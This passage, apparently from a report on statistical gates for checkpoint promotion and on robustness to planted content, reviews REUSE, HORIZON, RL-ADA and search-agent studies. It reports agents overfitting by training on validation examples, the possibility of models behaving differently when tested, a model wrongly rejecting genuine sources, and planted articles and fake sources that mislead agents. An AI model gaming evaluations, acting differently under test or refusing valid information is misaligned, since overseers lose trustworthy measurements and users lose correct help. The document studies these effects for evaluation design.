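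This no longer works if the team sees more detail. If the company reports which of the three conditions failed, a hold can take seven forms, and after five holds there are 16,807 possible histories. Reporting exact scores allows far more histories. The team needs detailed results to find out what is wrong with a checkpoint, but it can get them from a separate development set that the gate does not use.

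### How REUSE works

Some developers use one test to accept a whole series of changes, so there are many possible histories. Sun and colleagues designed a method called REUSE for this case. An AI system proposes changes to itself or to another system, and the method decides which ones to accept. The paper calls an accepted change a promotion, and a false promotion is one that brings no real improvement. Each round works as follows:

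- The proposer creates up to K candidates, using development data and the earlier decisions.
- REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on the same n test questions. It counts the questions that only the candidate gets right (wins) and those that only the current system gets right (losses).
- A paired sign test gives the probability of at least that many wins if each disagreement were a fair coin toss.
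- If this probability is below the limit for that round, the candidate passes. If several pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest gain.
- The proposer learns which candidate won promotion, if any, but sees no scores or individual answers.

The limit comes from an error budget, α, which is the tolerable chance of even one false promotion in the entire run. In round t, after p earlier promotions, each comparison receives

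δ = α · w_t · v_p / [C(t − 1, p) · K^(p + 1)]

The denominator counts the possible comparisons in round t after p earlier promotions. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions, K^p is the number of ways to choose the winners of those rounds, and the remaining factor of K counts the candidates in the current round. The weight w_t = 1/[t(t + 1)] divides the budget among rounds, and v_p = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] divides it among numbers of earlier promotions. Each set of weights sums to at most 1, so the budgets for all possible comparisons sum to at most α.

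With α = 0.05 and K = 8, a comparison's share of α in the first round is 0.05 × ½ × ½ ÷ 8, or about 0.0016. In round 10, after two promotions, it is 0.05 ÷ (110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about 2 in a billion. REUSE uses half of each share for the sign test and half for estimating the size of the improvement.

The table shows the consequences for a test of 2,000 questions when the candidate and the current system disagree on 10% of them, or about 200. The last column uses the paper's formula for the smallest true gain that the method can reliably detect, √(2d · ln(2/δ) / n), where d is the disagreement rate.

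| Round | Earlier promotions | Budget per comparison | Wins needed out of 200 | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 123 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00003 | 130 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 2 | 2 in a billion | 143 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1 in 85 million billion | 160 | 6.3 points |

The formula is an approximation for large tests. In the first round, a candidate with a true gain of 2.7 points would pass about three quarters of the time.

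The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement. The proof considers each possible history separately. Once the history is fixed, the next candidates depend only on that history, the development data and the proposer's own randomness. They have no other connection to the test questions, so the sign test is valid for each of them. The budget covers every possible history, including the one that occurs.

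The guarantee's main assumptions are that the test questions are a random sample that played no part in development and that the proposer learns about them only through the decisions. If test questions leak into the training data, the guarantee fails. It also covers only average performance on questions of the same kind, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently elsewhere.

Sun and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence has to grow with the number of past promotions at about the rate REUSE uses. Otherwise, a proposer that combines lucky changes as described above can eventually force a false promotion, even if it sees only the decisions. The proof uses an artificial model with graded scores, so it doesn't establish how often an ordinary developer would run into the problem.

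### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest from 54 measurements of the land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine learning program. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times with a reused test of 2,000 examples and 30 times with a reused test of 10,000. They set aside another 50,000 examples, which no rule used, to estimate whether each promotion was a real improvement.

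| Acceptance rule | Promotions per run (2,000 examples) | False promotions in 30 runs (2,000) | Final true gain (2,000) | False promotions in 30 runs (10,000) | Final true gain (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score, if above the current system's | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 71 | 7.19 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 3 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0 | 6.90 points |
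| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0 | 7.19 points |

With 2,000 examples, nearly one in five promotions under the highest-score rule was false. A larger test hardly helped, because the rule still accepted any positive difference. REUSE made no false promotions and ended with about the same true gain.

REUSE succeeded partly because, unlike the other rules, it first screened drafts on 20,000 development examples. In a follow-up with ten runs, it used the reused test only about four times per run. When Sun and colleagues had it use the test in every round, it made 1.0 promotions per run on 2,000 examples instead of 3.2. Screening saves the error budget for candidates that are likely to be real improvements. If only one candidate reaches the test each time, K is 1, and the budget for a fourth test after two promotions is 0.00007, far above 2 in a billion.

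The simple Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions, even though it didn't correct for adaptation and its proposer received exact scores. The experiment therefore supports correcting for selection and repetition. It doesn't show that the further correction for adaptation prevented any errors, so the case for that correction depends on the proof.

False promotions also did little damage to the final result. The highest-score rule made 75 of them and still finished level with REUSE because its many real improvements outweighed them. False passes matter more at a training-phase gate, where a single one can send an unready model into the next phase.

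The experiment measured only accuracy, not safety, on one classification task. Sun and colleagues leave control of several measures at once to future work. REUSE also tests whether a candidate is better than the current system, not whether it meets a fixed threshold, as an accuracy gate does. A developer could keep the error budget and replace the sign test with the binomial test against a fixed threshold, but the experiment did not include this variant.

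### Accepting changes without a margin

A gate that accepts any change as long as the score doesn't fall gives almost no protection against useless changes. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) used such a gate in an automated loop that repairs an AI agent. The agent answers questions about long chat histories, and another call to the same language model writes the repairs, which are mostly new instructions for reading the evidence. A repair first had to help on 50 development questions. The loop then accepted it if accuracy on 100 held-out questions did not fall.

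Nakajima ran the loop on five divisions of the questions. In four of them, held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points. In the fifth, it began at 78%, reached 85% after one of six promotions and ended at 79%.

The five changes to the reading instructions in that run show how the gate allowed this. The sign test column gives the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the change had no effect.

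| Change to instructions | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Measured gain | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 point | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7 points | 3% |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 9 points | 2% |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 points | 62% |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 point | 50% |

An ordinary 5% sign test would have accepted only changes 2 and 3. The zero threshold accepted all five, including the last two, which were no better than chance. The gains can't be added together because later changes often affected the same questions as earlier ones. Nakajima therefore describes the problem as promotions that failed to build on each other, rather than accumulated gains that were later lost. The 85% was also a high point on a test of only 100 questions, so some of the apparent fall to 79% may be noise.

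A long series of promotions isn't always harmful. In the most successful run, the loop made four promotions, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%, and no step broke more than one answer. Nakajima proposes requiring a gain larger than the noise and stopping once the gains level off. The software already allows a higher threshold, and a comment in the code suggests about 2 points. A statistical test would be stricter. For a single candidate in the first round, REUSE's sign-test limit is about 0.6%, and none of the five changes in the table would meet it. The first repair in the most successful run would have passed, because it fixed eight answers and broke none, giving a sign-test probability of 0.4%.

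Small permitted losses can also add up when each new version is compared only with the one before it. If every update may be 2 points worse than the last, five updates can lose 10 points without breaking the rule. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. It occurred regularly in their simulations of simple approval policies. They controlled it by also comparing each update with earlier approved versions and limiting errors over the whole series. The company's gate avoids the problem within a phase because its baseline stays fixed, but losses could still add up across phases if the company chose a new baseline for each one.

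### How much reuse distorts results in practice

The theory describes the worst case, in which a developer exploits every test result. Researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years, and the evidence suggests much less overfitting than the worst case would produce. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarises two earlier studies. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over, so overfitting to the old tests was probably not the main reason for the drop. The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Competitors could see the public results and adapt to them,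 but the study found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Bertran and colleagues then tested AI agents that do machine learning research. On eight datasets, covering tasks such as image classification and language modelling, an agent revised a training program for up to several hundred rounds and saw its validation score each time. Scores on a hidden set rose along with the visible ones, with no sign of overfitting. On all eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better. This suggests that a gate can hide exact scores without slowing development much.

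They attribute this to successful training methods being simple to describe. They asked one agent to summarise a method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a new agent that had never seen the validation results. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, the new agent matched the original to within 5%. A summary that short can carry little information about the quirks of a particular test.

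The mathematics resembles the counting of histories in REUSE. If a developer can arrive at only M different models, then with probability 1 − δ the gap between test score and true accuracy is, for all of them, at most

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

On 5,000 questions with δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.9 points for a single model and 4.2 points for a million models, so having a million times as many models only about doubles it. On the company's 500 questions, the limit for a million models is 13 points, far more than the 5 points between an unready checkpoint and a ready one. A developer with a small test can't rely on this formula and has to hope that the usual pattern holds.

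The pattern did not hold when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Some agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. These false gains disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce the method from a short summary, without the validation examples. Treating a failed reproduction as a sign of overfitting caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints but also flagged 6 of the other 64. A company could use the same check on a suspicious pass if it can afford to repeat the training.

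These findings are consistent with those of Sun and colleagues. In their experiment with 2,000 examples, the highest-score rule overstated its final improvement by only 0.43 points after 200 rounds, even though nearly a fifth of its promotions were false. Reusing a test can leave the overall trend almost unchanged and still cause errors in decisions that depend on small differences. Reuse should matter little for a checkpoint far above the pass threshold, but much more for one that passes by two or three questions.

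The risk also depends on how the team responds to a hold. A team that changes the learning rate or adds more manuals of every kind resembles the agents that didn't overfit. But if it reads the failed questions and writes similar training examples, it is closer to the agents that had the validation examples, and the score will soon be a poor measure of how the model does on other questions.

The company could use its 500 familiar questions for the weekly checks and keep another 500, which no one on the training team has seen, for a second test. A checkpoint would take the second test only once, after passing a weekly check. Nakajima suggests a similar final check on questions that the loop has never used. An unready checkpoint with a true accuracy of 85% has only a 4.3% chance of answering at least 439 of the new questions correctly, regardless of what the team learned from the weekly results.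 If a checkpoint fails the second test, the company needs either a new set of questions for the next attempt or a stricter threshold to account for the extra attempt.

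## Experiments in which a gate decided when training advanced

A statistically sound gate may still not produce a better model. To test whether it does, a developer would train three models on the same stages with the same total training. One would advance when it passed the joint gate, one when it reached a threshold on a single score, and one at fixed times. The fixed times should match the average stage lengths in the gated run, because otherwise a difference between the models might come only from a faster or slower pace.

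No published experiment appears to have made all of these comparisons. Zabounidis and colleagues came close with their survival-game agents by changing only the threshold. The stricter threshold helped on some tasks but not others. In most other studies, the gated run also differs from the ungated one in its data, task order or training method, so only part of any improvement may be due to the gate.

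### What a schedule achieves without a gate

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses a method called Staged-Competence to train language models to refuse harmful requests. The method sorts pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard and divides them into three equal groups. A pair counts as easy if the original model's own answer is much closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Despite its name, the method trains on each group for a fixed number of passes, usually five, and never tests the model's competence.

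Within each stage, harder pairs become available according to the clock:

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) · t/T + c₀²)

Here c(t) is the share of the group, starting with the easiest pairs, that the model can train on at step t of T, and c₀ is the share available at the start. If c₀ is 0.1, the model begins with the easiest 10% and has 71% available halfway through the stage, regardless of how much it has learned.

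The table shows the average share of harmful answers on three safety benchmarks, across three models with three training runs each.

| Method | Stages | Order of examples | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | One | Random | 23.5% |
| Sequential | One | Easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Three | Random within each stage | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One | Harder pairs join gradually | 13.9% |
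| Staged-Competence | Three | Harder pairs join gradually within each stage | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence also reduced the success rate of five kinds of attack from 37.4% to 20.9%. Every method used the same total number of training steps, except that one of the three models had slightly less training under Staged-Competence. Harmful answers fell by 25 points on one model and by about 8 on each of the other two.

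A fixed schedule cut harmful answers by more than half without any gate. If a gated curriculum outperforms training without stages, the stages alone might explain the improvement. To show that the gate helped, a developer has to compare the gated curriculum with a good fixed schedule.

### From automatic domain randomization to HORIZON

Robotics researchers have used gates to widen the range of training conditions for several years. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which trains a robot hand in simulations with varying friction, gravity and other properties. Training starts with a single setting, based on measurements of the real robot. The method then repeats these steps:

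- Choose one property at random and set it to the edge of its current range.
- Test the model there and store the score.
- Once there are enough scores, take their average. If it reaches a high threshold, widen the range by one step. If it is at or below a low threshold, narrow the range by one step.

When average performance is between the two thresholds, the method changes nothing. When it falls below the lower one, the method makes the conditions easier but keeps the current model, along with any damage from recent training. On the real hand, OpenAI compared the method with ranges that engineers had set manually. The automatic ranges could grow much wider than the manual ones, so the comparison does not show how much the thresholds contributed.

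Bai and colleagues added a comparison with an earlier checkpoint and the option of returning to it. Their method, HORIZON, trains simulated four-legged robots to follow movement commands under increasingly difficult physical conditions. These fall into seven groups: motor strength, mass, pushes, ground contact, inertia, centre of mass and starting position. In each phase, HORIZON widens the range of one group, trains the robot's controller on it, and applies two tests.

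The feasibility test uses the new, harder range:

- The robot's attempts must last at least 85% of the maximum length on average, which means that it rarely falls early.
- Its error in following commands must be no more than 0.5.

The comparison test returns the controller to the conditions of the last successful checkpoint:

- Its error must be no more than 1.05 times the checkpoint's error.
- Its total reward must be no more than 5% below the checkpoint's reward.

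The controller must meet all four limits. If it does, HORIZON saves it as the new checkpoint and keeps the wider range. The baseline therefore moves with every success, which makes bio-creep possible.

If the controller fails, HORIZON reloads the last successful checkpoint and discards the training since then. This is called rollback. HORIZON next tries another group or a smaller step in the same one:

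next range = f* + 0.4 · (f⁻ − f*)

where f* is the edge of the mastered range and f⁻ is the point of failure. If the robot can handle 1.5 times its normal mass but fails at 2.0, the next attempt is at 1.7. If even the smallest step fails, HORIZON marks that point as a limit and stops pushing in that direction.

The company could use the same procedure in its second phase. If a checkpoint performs well when 10% of the documents are forged but fails the gate after training with 30%, the company would return to the earlier checkpoint and train with 18%.

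### How much of HORIZON's success comes from the gate

To test rollback, Bai and colleagues trained one version without it and another that faced the full range of hard conditions from the start. Neither did well, and the version without rollback could not reliably keep the robot upright in the hard conditions. This is the only comparison in the study that isolates part of the gating procedure. It suggests that holding a model back may achieve little if training then continues from a damaged copy. The evidence is limited because the results appear only as points on a chart and the runs did not all have the same amount of training.

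Failed phases in the full version often led to later success. For example, the controller failed on a wider range of motor strengths after about 4,500 training iterations, but later passed on a much wider range after practising on intermediate ones.

The study's main results come from a test that pushes all seven groups beyond realistic conditions at once. Each is an average over five training runs.

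| Training method | Success rate | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| HORIZON, four core groups | 36.8% | Trains on motor strength, mass, pushes and centre of mass |
| HORIZON, all seven groups | 28.1% | Same gate, more groups |
| GRAM | 22.7% | Different controller design |
| Distillation of several experts | 16.5% | Combines controllers that each trained on one group |
| Active domain randomization | 14.7% | Different rule for choosing conditions |

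Both HORIZON versions use the same gate, so the 8.7-point gap between them reflects the choice of groups. The core version's advantage also depends on the test, since it did better on only three of six combinations of conditions that Bai and colleagues had not used to choose the core groups, and worse on the rest.

Active domain randomization is a different method from OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, although both are abbreviated ADR. Its fairest comparison is with the version of HORIZON that trains on all seven groups, and that version succeeded almost twice as often. But the two methods also choose training conditions differently, so that difference, as well as the gate, could explain the gap.

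The evidence for a joint gate comes from the training logs. Bai and colleagues examined 1,509 phases from 65 runs and measured how much the mastered range grew over the next three gate decisions.

| Result of the phase | Phases | Average attempt, as share of maximum | Reward relative to checkpoint | Later growth of range | Phases followed by growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 656 | 86.5% | 1.04 | 0.064 | 85.8% |
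| Passed feasibility, failed comparison | 414 | 89.1% | 0.78 | 0.029 | 55.6% |
| Attempts too short | 433 | 68.2% | 0.39 | 0.010 | 16.2% |

The three groups add up to 1,503 phases, six fewer than the stated total. Of the 1,070 phases that passed the feasibility test, nearly 39% failed the comparison. In those phases the robot stayed upright slightly longer than in the phases that passed both tests, but it earned much less reward than the checkpoint had under the old conditions. A gate based only on attempt length would have missed this loss.

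The joint score also predicted later progress better than attempt length alone did. Its rank correlation with growth was 0.52, compared with 0.35 for attempt length (1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated).

But the gate influenced this later progress. After a failure, HORIZON returned to an older controller and often tried a smaller step, which would tend to slow growth even if the gate's decisions were no better than chance. A fairer test would be to ignore the comparison's result in a random share of phases and see how those runs developed. Bai and colleagues did not train any robots with the length test alone, so we can conclude from the logs that the joint gate predicts progress, but not that it produces a better robot.

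### A win rate against an opponent that also trains

*RL-ADA* trained a customer-service agent against an opponent that learned from the agent's mistakes, whereas HORIZON tests its controller under physical conditions that do not react to it. The agent, a model with 3 billion parameters, handled banking requests and had to choose one of six tools, such as disputing a charge. The opponent, with 7 billion parameters, played the customer and earned a reward when the agent chose the wrong tool. Between matches, one model retrained, mostly on conversations it had lost, while the other stayed fixed.

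The stopping rule required two consecutive win rates of at least 60% that were no more than 5 points apart. It could end training after the third match at the earliest.

| Match | Who trained beforehand | Agent's win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0.59 | |
| 2 | Agent | 0.68 | +0.09 |
| 3 | Opponent | 0.56 | −0.12 |
| 4 | Agent | 0.64 | +0.08 |
| 5 | Opponent | 0.62 | −0.02 |

The win rate rose each time the agent trained and fell each time the opponent did. The agent was the same in matches 2 and 3, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.56 must be due to a better opponent or noise. In a sample of conversations, the opponent became less vague over time. It more often named the general subject of its request while surrounding it with realistic but distracting detail. In one case, the customer wondered whether they had accidentally ordered two drinks, and the agent transferred the call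 to a person when it should have disputed the charge.

Scores against a changing opponent are hard to compare over time. The agent's final score of 0.62 is only slightly above its initial 0.59, but by then its opponent had trained twice. *RL-ADA* does not report a match between the final agent and the original opponent, which would have shown the agent's progress directly. The company could avoid this problem by testing on a fixed set of forged documents as well as any new ones an adversary produces.

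The stability limit is also too strict for a test this noisy. Each win rate has a standard deviation of 0.08. If the errors in two matches are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2, or 0.113. An agent whose true win rate never changed would stay within the 0.05 limit only about 34% of the time. If 0.08 is instead the standard deviation of a single run, the figure rises to about 47%, because each win rate is an average of two runs.

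Together, the two requirements produce few false passes but many false holds. Under the larger noise estimate, an agent with a steady true win rate of 0.55 would meet both in about 5% of pairs of matches. An agent with a steady rate of 0.65, which ought to pass, would meet both only about 25% of the time. Training stopped at match 5, when the measured change was 0.02, but a change that small is weak evidence that the true rate had settled.

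For a perfectly stable agent to meet the 0.05 limit 90% of the time, the test's variance would have to fall to about a fourteenth of its current level. Adding conversations alone might not reduce it that much. Each match had 180 conversations, and if they were independent, the standard deviation of the match result would be only about 0.04. The remaining noise probably comes from differences between runs or from the small number of scenarios, so the developers would need more runs and scenarios as well.

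The limit also counts improvement as instability. The agent would have failed it when its score rose by 0.08 before match 4. A developer who mainly wants to catch declines could limit only drops in the score, or test the same checkpoint twice.

In a separate test on 12 fixed scenarios, the agent's accuracy in choosing tools rose from 75% to 100%, and the share of conversations that met every requirement rose from 25% to 50%. The share that failed outright stayed at 33%, although the failures were now in procedure and conversation quality. The test gives only a rough idea of the improvement because, with so few scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval around the final 50% runs from about 25% to 75%. *RL-ADA* also did not train a second agent for a fixed number of matches, so the result does not show whether the stopping rule helped.

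### Stability tests and the maximum stage length

STAGE, the method by which Tong and colleagues add one quality at a time to a language model's training, measures stability by a gap: the difference between a quality's latest average score and its highest average so far in that stage. It adds the next quality when two conditions hold for all the current ones:

- The latest gap is below a set limit.
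- The sum of the gaps over a recent window is below another limit.

These tests detect only falls in the score. The gap is zero whenever the latest score is also the highest so far. A model that has learned nothing and stays at 0.20 would therefore pass, and so would one that is still learning quickly and improves with every batch. The first batch of every stage would also pass, so the software presumably waits for several batches before it applies the tests.

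Tong and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The average score on 16 benchmarks was 38.1 with neither stability test, 41.7 with the latest-gap test, 41.6 with the window test and 42.2 with both. Using both tests was about half a point better than using one, but each figure comes from a single training run, so chance could explain the difference. Using either test alone was about 3.5 points better than using neither, but this gain might come from introducing qualities gradually rather than from the timing of each addition. Tong and colleagues list a fixed schedule without gates among the comparisons still to be made.

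Their experiment with the patience budget, the step limit after which training advances anyway, comes closer to comparing a gate with a schedule. Limits of 15, 30 and 100 steps gave average scores of 42.5, 44.5 and 45.2. (A different model graded these runs, so the scores are not comparable with those above.)

With a limit of 15 steps, all 14 additions take place within about 210 steps even if the scores never settle, so the method resembles a fast schedule. With a limit of 100 steps, the time limit could have triggered at most five of the 14 additions in the 600-step run, so the stability tests must have triggered at least nine. The better score with the longer limit is consistent with a benefit from gating, but a slow fixed schedule might have done equally well.

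A stability test is more informative together with a minimum score. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-learning-driven hierarchical multi-agent deep reinforcement learning for collaborative scheduling*, used both to train a system that assigns orders to manufacturers and delivery vehicles. Training had six stages, from 10 orders, 5 manufacturers and 3 vehicles to 20 orders, 10 manufacturers and 5 vehicles. The system advanced when its last 20 attempts met two conditions:

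- The average result was better than a threshold based on the best solutions from conventional scheduling rules for a problem of that size.
- The standard deviation was less than 5% of the average.

A stable system can still fail the stability condition if the problems differ in difficulty. In the final tests, completion times varied by about 15% between problems, three times the limit. The training problems must have varied much less, or the system would almost never have advanced. Reusing the same tasks, as suggested for the company's weekly comparisons, would avoid this source of variation.

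On the largest problems, the gated system took an average of 1,765 minutes to complete all orders, 42 minutes (2.3%) less than a system trained only on problems of that size. This difference is small compared with the variation between the 100 test problems. If each system had faced a different set of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 37 minutes. Using the same problems for both would make the comparison more precise, but Dong and colleagues do not report the difference for each problem.

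The gated system had a larger advantage, almost 10%, on some smaller problems. But only the gated system had trained on smaller problems in its early stages, and that training alone could explain the result. The study did not include a fixed schedule with the same six stages to test this.

These methods also differ in what they do when a model keeps failing:

| Method | After a failed test | If the model never passes |
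|---|---|---|
| Automatic domain randomization | Keeps the model and may narrow the range | Continues at the current level or an easier one |
| HORIZON | Reloads the last successful checkpoint and tries a smaller step or another group | Stops widening that range |
| *RL-ADA* | Retrains the agent or its opponent | Stops after eight matches |
| STAGE | Continues the same stage | Advances at the time limit |
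| Dong and colleagues' method | Continues the same stage | Continues indefinitely |

A time limit keeps a model from getting stuck at a threshold it can't reach, but advancing the model automatically at the limit can let it through before it is ready, which the gate was meant to prevent. The company would do better to stop at the limit and find out why the checkpoint keeps failing. The threshold may be too high, the test too noisy, or the training data unsuitable. Advancing automatically makes more sense when the next stage still includes the old tasks, as in STAGE, because the model can keep improving on them.

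### Testing the gate with a damaged model

A developer can check whether a gate works without training a model through the next phase. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* checked a gate this way in SIFT, a system that regularly retrains a document classifier and replaces the current version only if the new one passes. The gate blocks any new version that scores lower than the current one on an important category.

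The important category was business news, measured by F1 score, which combines the share of business articles the classifier finds with the share of its "business" labels that are correct. The original classifier scored 0.609. The gate accepted two improved versions, at 0.694 and 0.693, and blocked the damaged one, which scored 0.345 after training with wrong labels on 60% of the business articles.

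This confirms that the gate can reject a model, whereas the humanoid robot's gate rejected none in seven decisions. It doesn't show how small a loss the gate can detect. The damaged version lost 0.264, so even a gate that tolerated a loss of 0.25 would have made the same three decisions. SIFT tolerates no measured loss, and a rule that strict will also block many equally good models by chance. How often this happens depends on the regression margin.

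A more informative test would use several levels of damage. The researchers could mislabel 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the business articles, train several classifiers at each level, and record how often the gate blocked them. They could then report the smallest loss that the gate detects reliably and how often it blocks undamaged classifiers.

The company would need to damage its checkpoints in three different ways, because its gate has three conditions. It could train one checkpoint on wrong answers, another to trust every document, and a third until it stopped declining dangerous requests. If the gate held back all three, but only because of low accuracy, the test would not yet have shown that the other two conditions could catch a damaged checkpoint.

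## Experiments on accuracy and adversarial content: why neither score can replace the other

A model can fail most adversarial questions and still have a high average. Suppose a test has 950 ordinary questions and 50 adversarial ones, and a model answers 98% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 20% of the adversarial ones. It gets 931 + 10 = 941 of the 1,000 questions right, or 94.1%, which passes a 90% threshold. It would still score 93.1% if it got every adversarial question wrong.

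Changing the mix of honest and forged documents doesn't solve the problem. The company in the example requires 85% on honest documents and 50% on forged ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, those two minimums average 67.5%. A model that scores 100% on honest documents and 35% on forged ones has the same average, and so does one that scores 45% and 90%, though each misses one of the minimums.

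### Resisting deception by refusing or failing to engage

A model can also resist every deception by refusing to answer or by doubting every source, an extreme version of checkpoint B in the original example.

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports both this failure and its opposite in the same experiment. The researchers tested 13 models that search the web and recommend products or services. For each of 44 questions, they planted content promoting a brand in the search results in six ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted brand in 264 tests.

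They also ran a smaller experiment in which two models gave advice on add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. In one condition, the search results were genuine; in the other, three fake sources recommended an add-on that did not exist.

| Model | Useful answers with genuine results | Recommended the fake add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

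GPT-5.4-mini would get a perfect score on a test with only genuine results, and Claude would get one on a test that counted only successful deceptions. But Claude wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of its ten answers to genuine results. The problem may be narrow, because Claude made no such error in 11 tests with other software. The experiment shows that this failure happens but is too small to show how often.

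Some models look robust because they can't do the task. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI agents follow citations from one academic paper to another and added fake papers that led them in circles. GPT-4o entered these traps in 94.6% of runs, while Llama-3-70B rarely did. But Llama both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only eight runs, and it entered the trap in seven of them. Zhan and colleagues therefore classify such agents as untested.

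A gate can separate these cases by recording whether the model answers each adversarial question correctly, repeats the planted falsehood, or does anything else, including refusing. The company's gate counts only correct answers towards its 50% floor. If the documents leave the matter open, reporting a conflict is the correct answer.

### The Synthetic Web experiment

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how much damage one false article does when the truth is easy to find elsewhere. They used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites, about 43% of which were unreliable by design. The laws, companies and events were fictional, so a model could not answer from memory. They also had GPT-5 try each question four times without any articles, and removed every question it got right at least twice.

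Six models then answered 587 questions ten times each under two conditions. In both, they could search and read articles for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial condition, a false article written for the question appeared first in the results of the first search. Everything else stayed the same, and several independent articles still supported the true answer. The instructions included a warning that some articles might contain fabrications and advice to compare sources.

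One question was about the maximum penalty under a fictional law. At least four articles gave the true figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist and called the true figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

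GPT-5's overall accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The ten attempts at each question are not independent, so the published margin of about one point is too narrow. But even with one attempt per question, the standard error would be about 2 points, far smaller than the 47-point drop.

People could still answer most of the questions in the adversarial condition. Using the same search tool on a sample of 50 questions, they scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample is too small for a precise comparison with the models.

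The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy collapsed. Calibration error and Brier scores worsened for every model that could do the task at all. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when models rated the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology. Where the planted content had succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model rated the same answers 0.30. The people running a gate therefore can't rely on a checkpoint's own confidence to tell them it has been misled.

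Shah and Ozgur suggest that models give too much weight to the first search result. Their experiment couldn't test this, because the false article was always first. Chen and colleagues did vary the position for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and found no significant effect. The number of apparently independent sources did matter. In one type of attack, the model recommended the planted brand 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source made little difference. The company should therefore vary how many forged documents agree, as well as where they appear.

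### Later results with newer models

Newer models do much better on ordinary research tasks but remain easy to mislead. *DRNOISE* (2026) has 100 tasks whose answers must be worked out from scattered business records. Two separate sets of records lead to the correct answer, but no document states it directly. The adversarial version adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it |
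|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Web* | GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| *Synthetic Web* | o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| *Synthetic Web* | o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| *Synthetic Web* | GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| *DRNOISE* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| *DRNOISE* | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| *DRNOISE* | Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% |

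The two experiments used different tasks, so scores can be compared only within each experiment. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the ordinary version but almost 15 points lower on the adversarial one. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate without the false document, but when it was added, MiMo switched to the planted answer on 96% of the tasks it had previously got right, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4. Qwen3-32B would rank first if a gate measured robustness by the size of the drop, but it lost only 7 points mainly because it had so few correct answers to lose.

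GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every adversarial run, but it stopped searching sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches compared with 7.1 in runs without the false document. When it received all the relevant records at once, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. It could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence, but it often accepted the direct answer before gathering enough.

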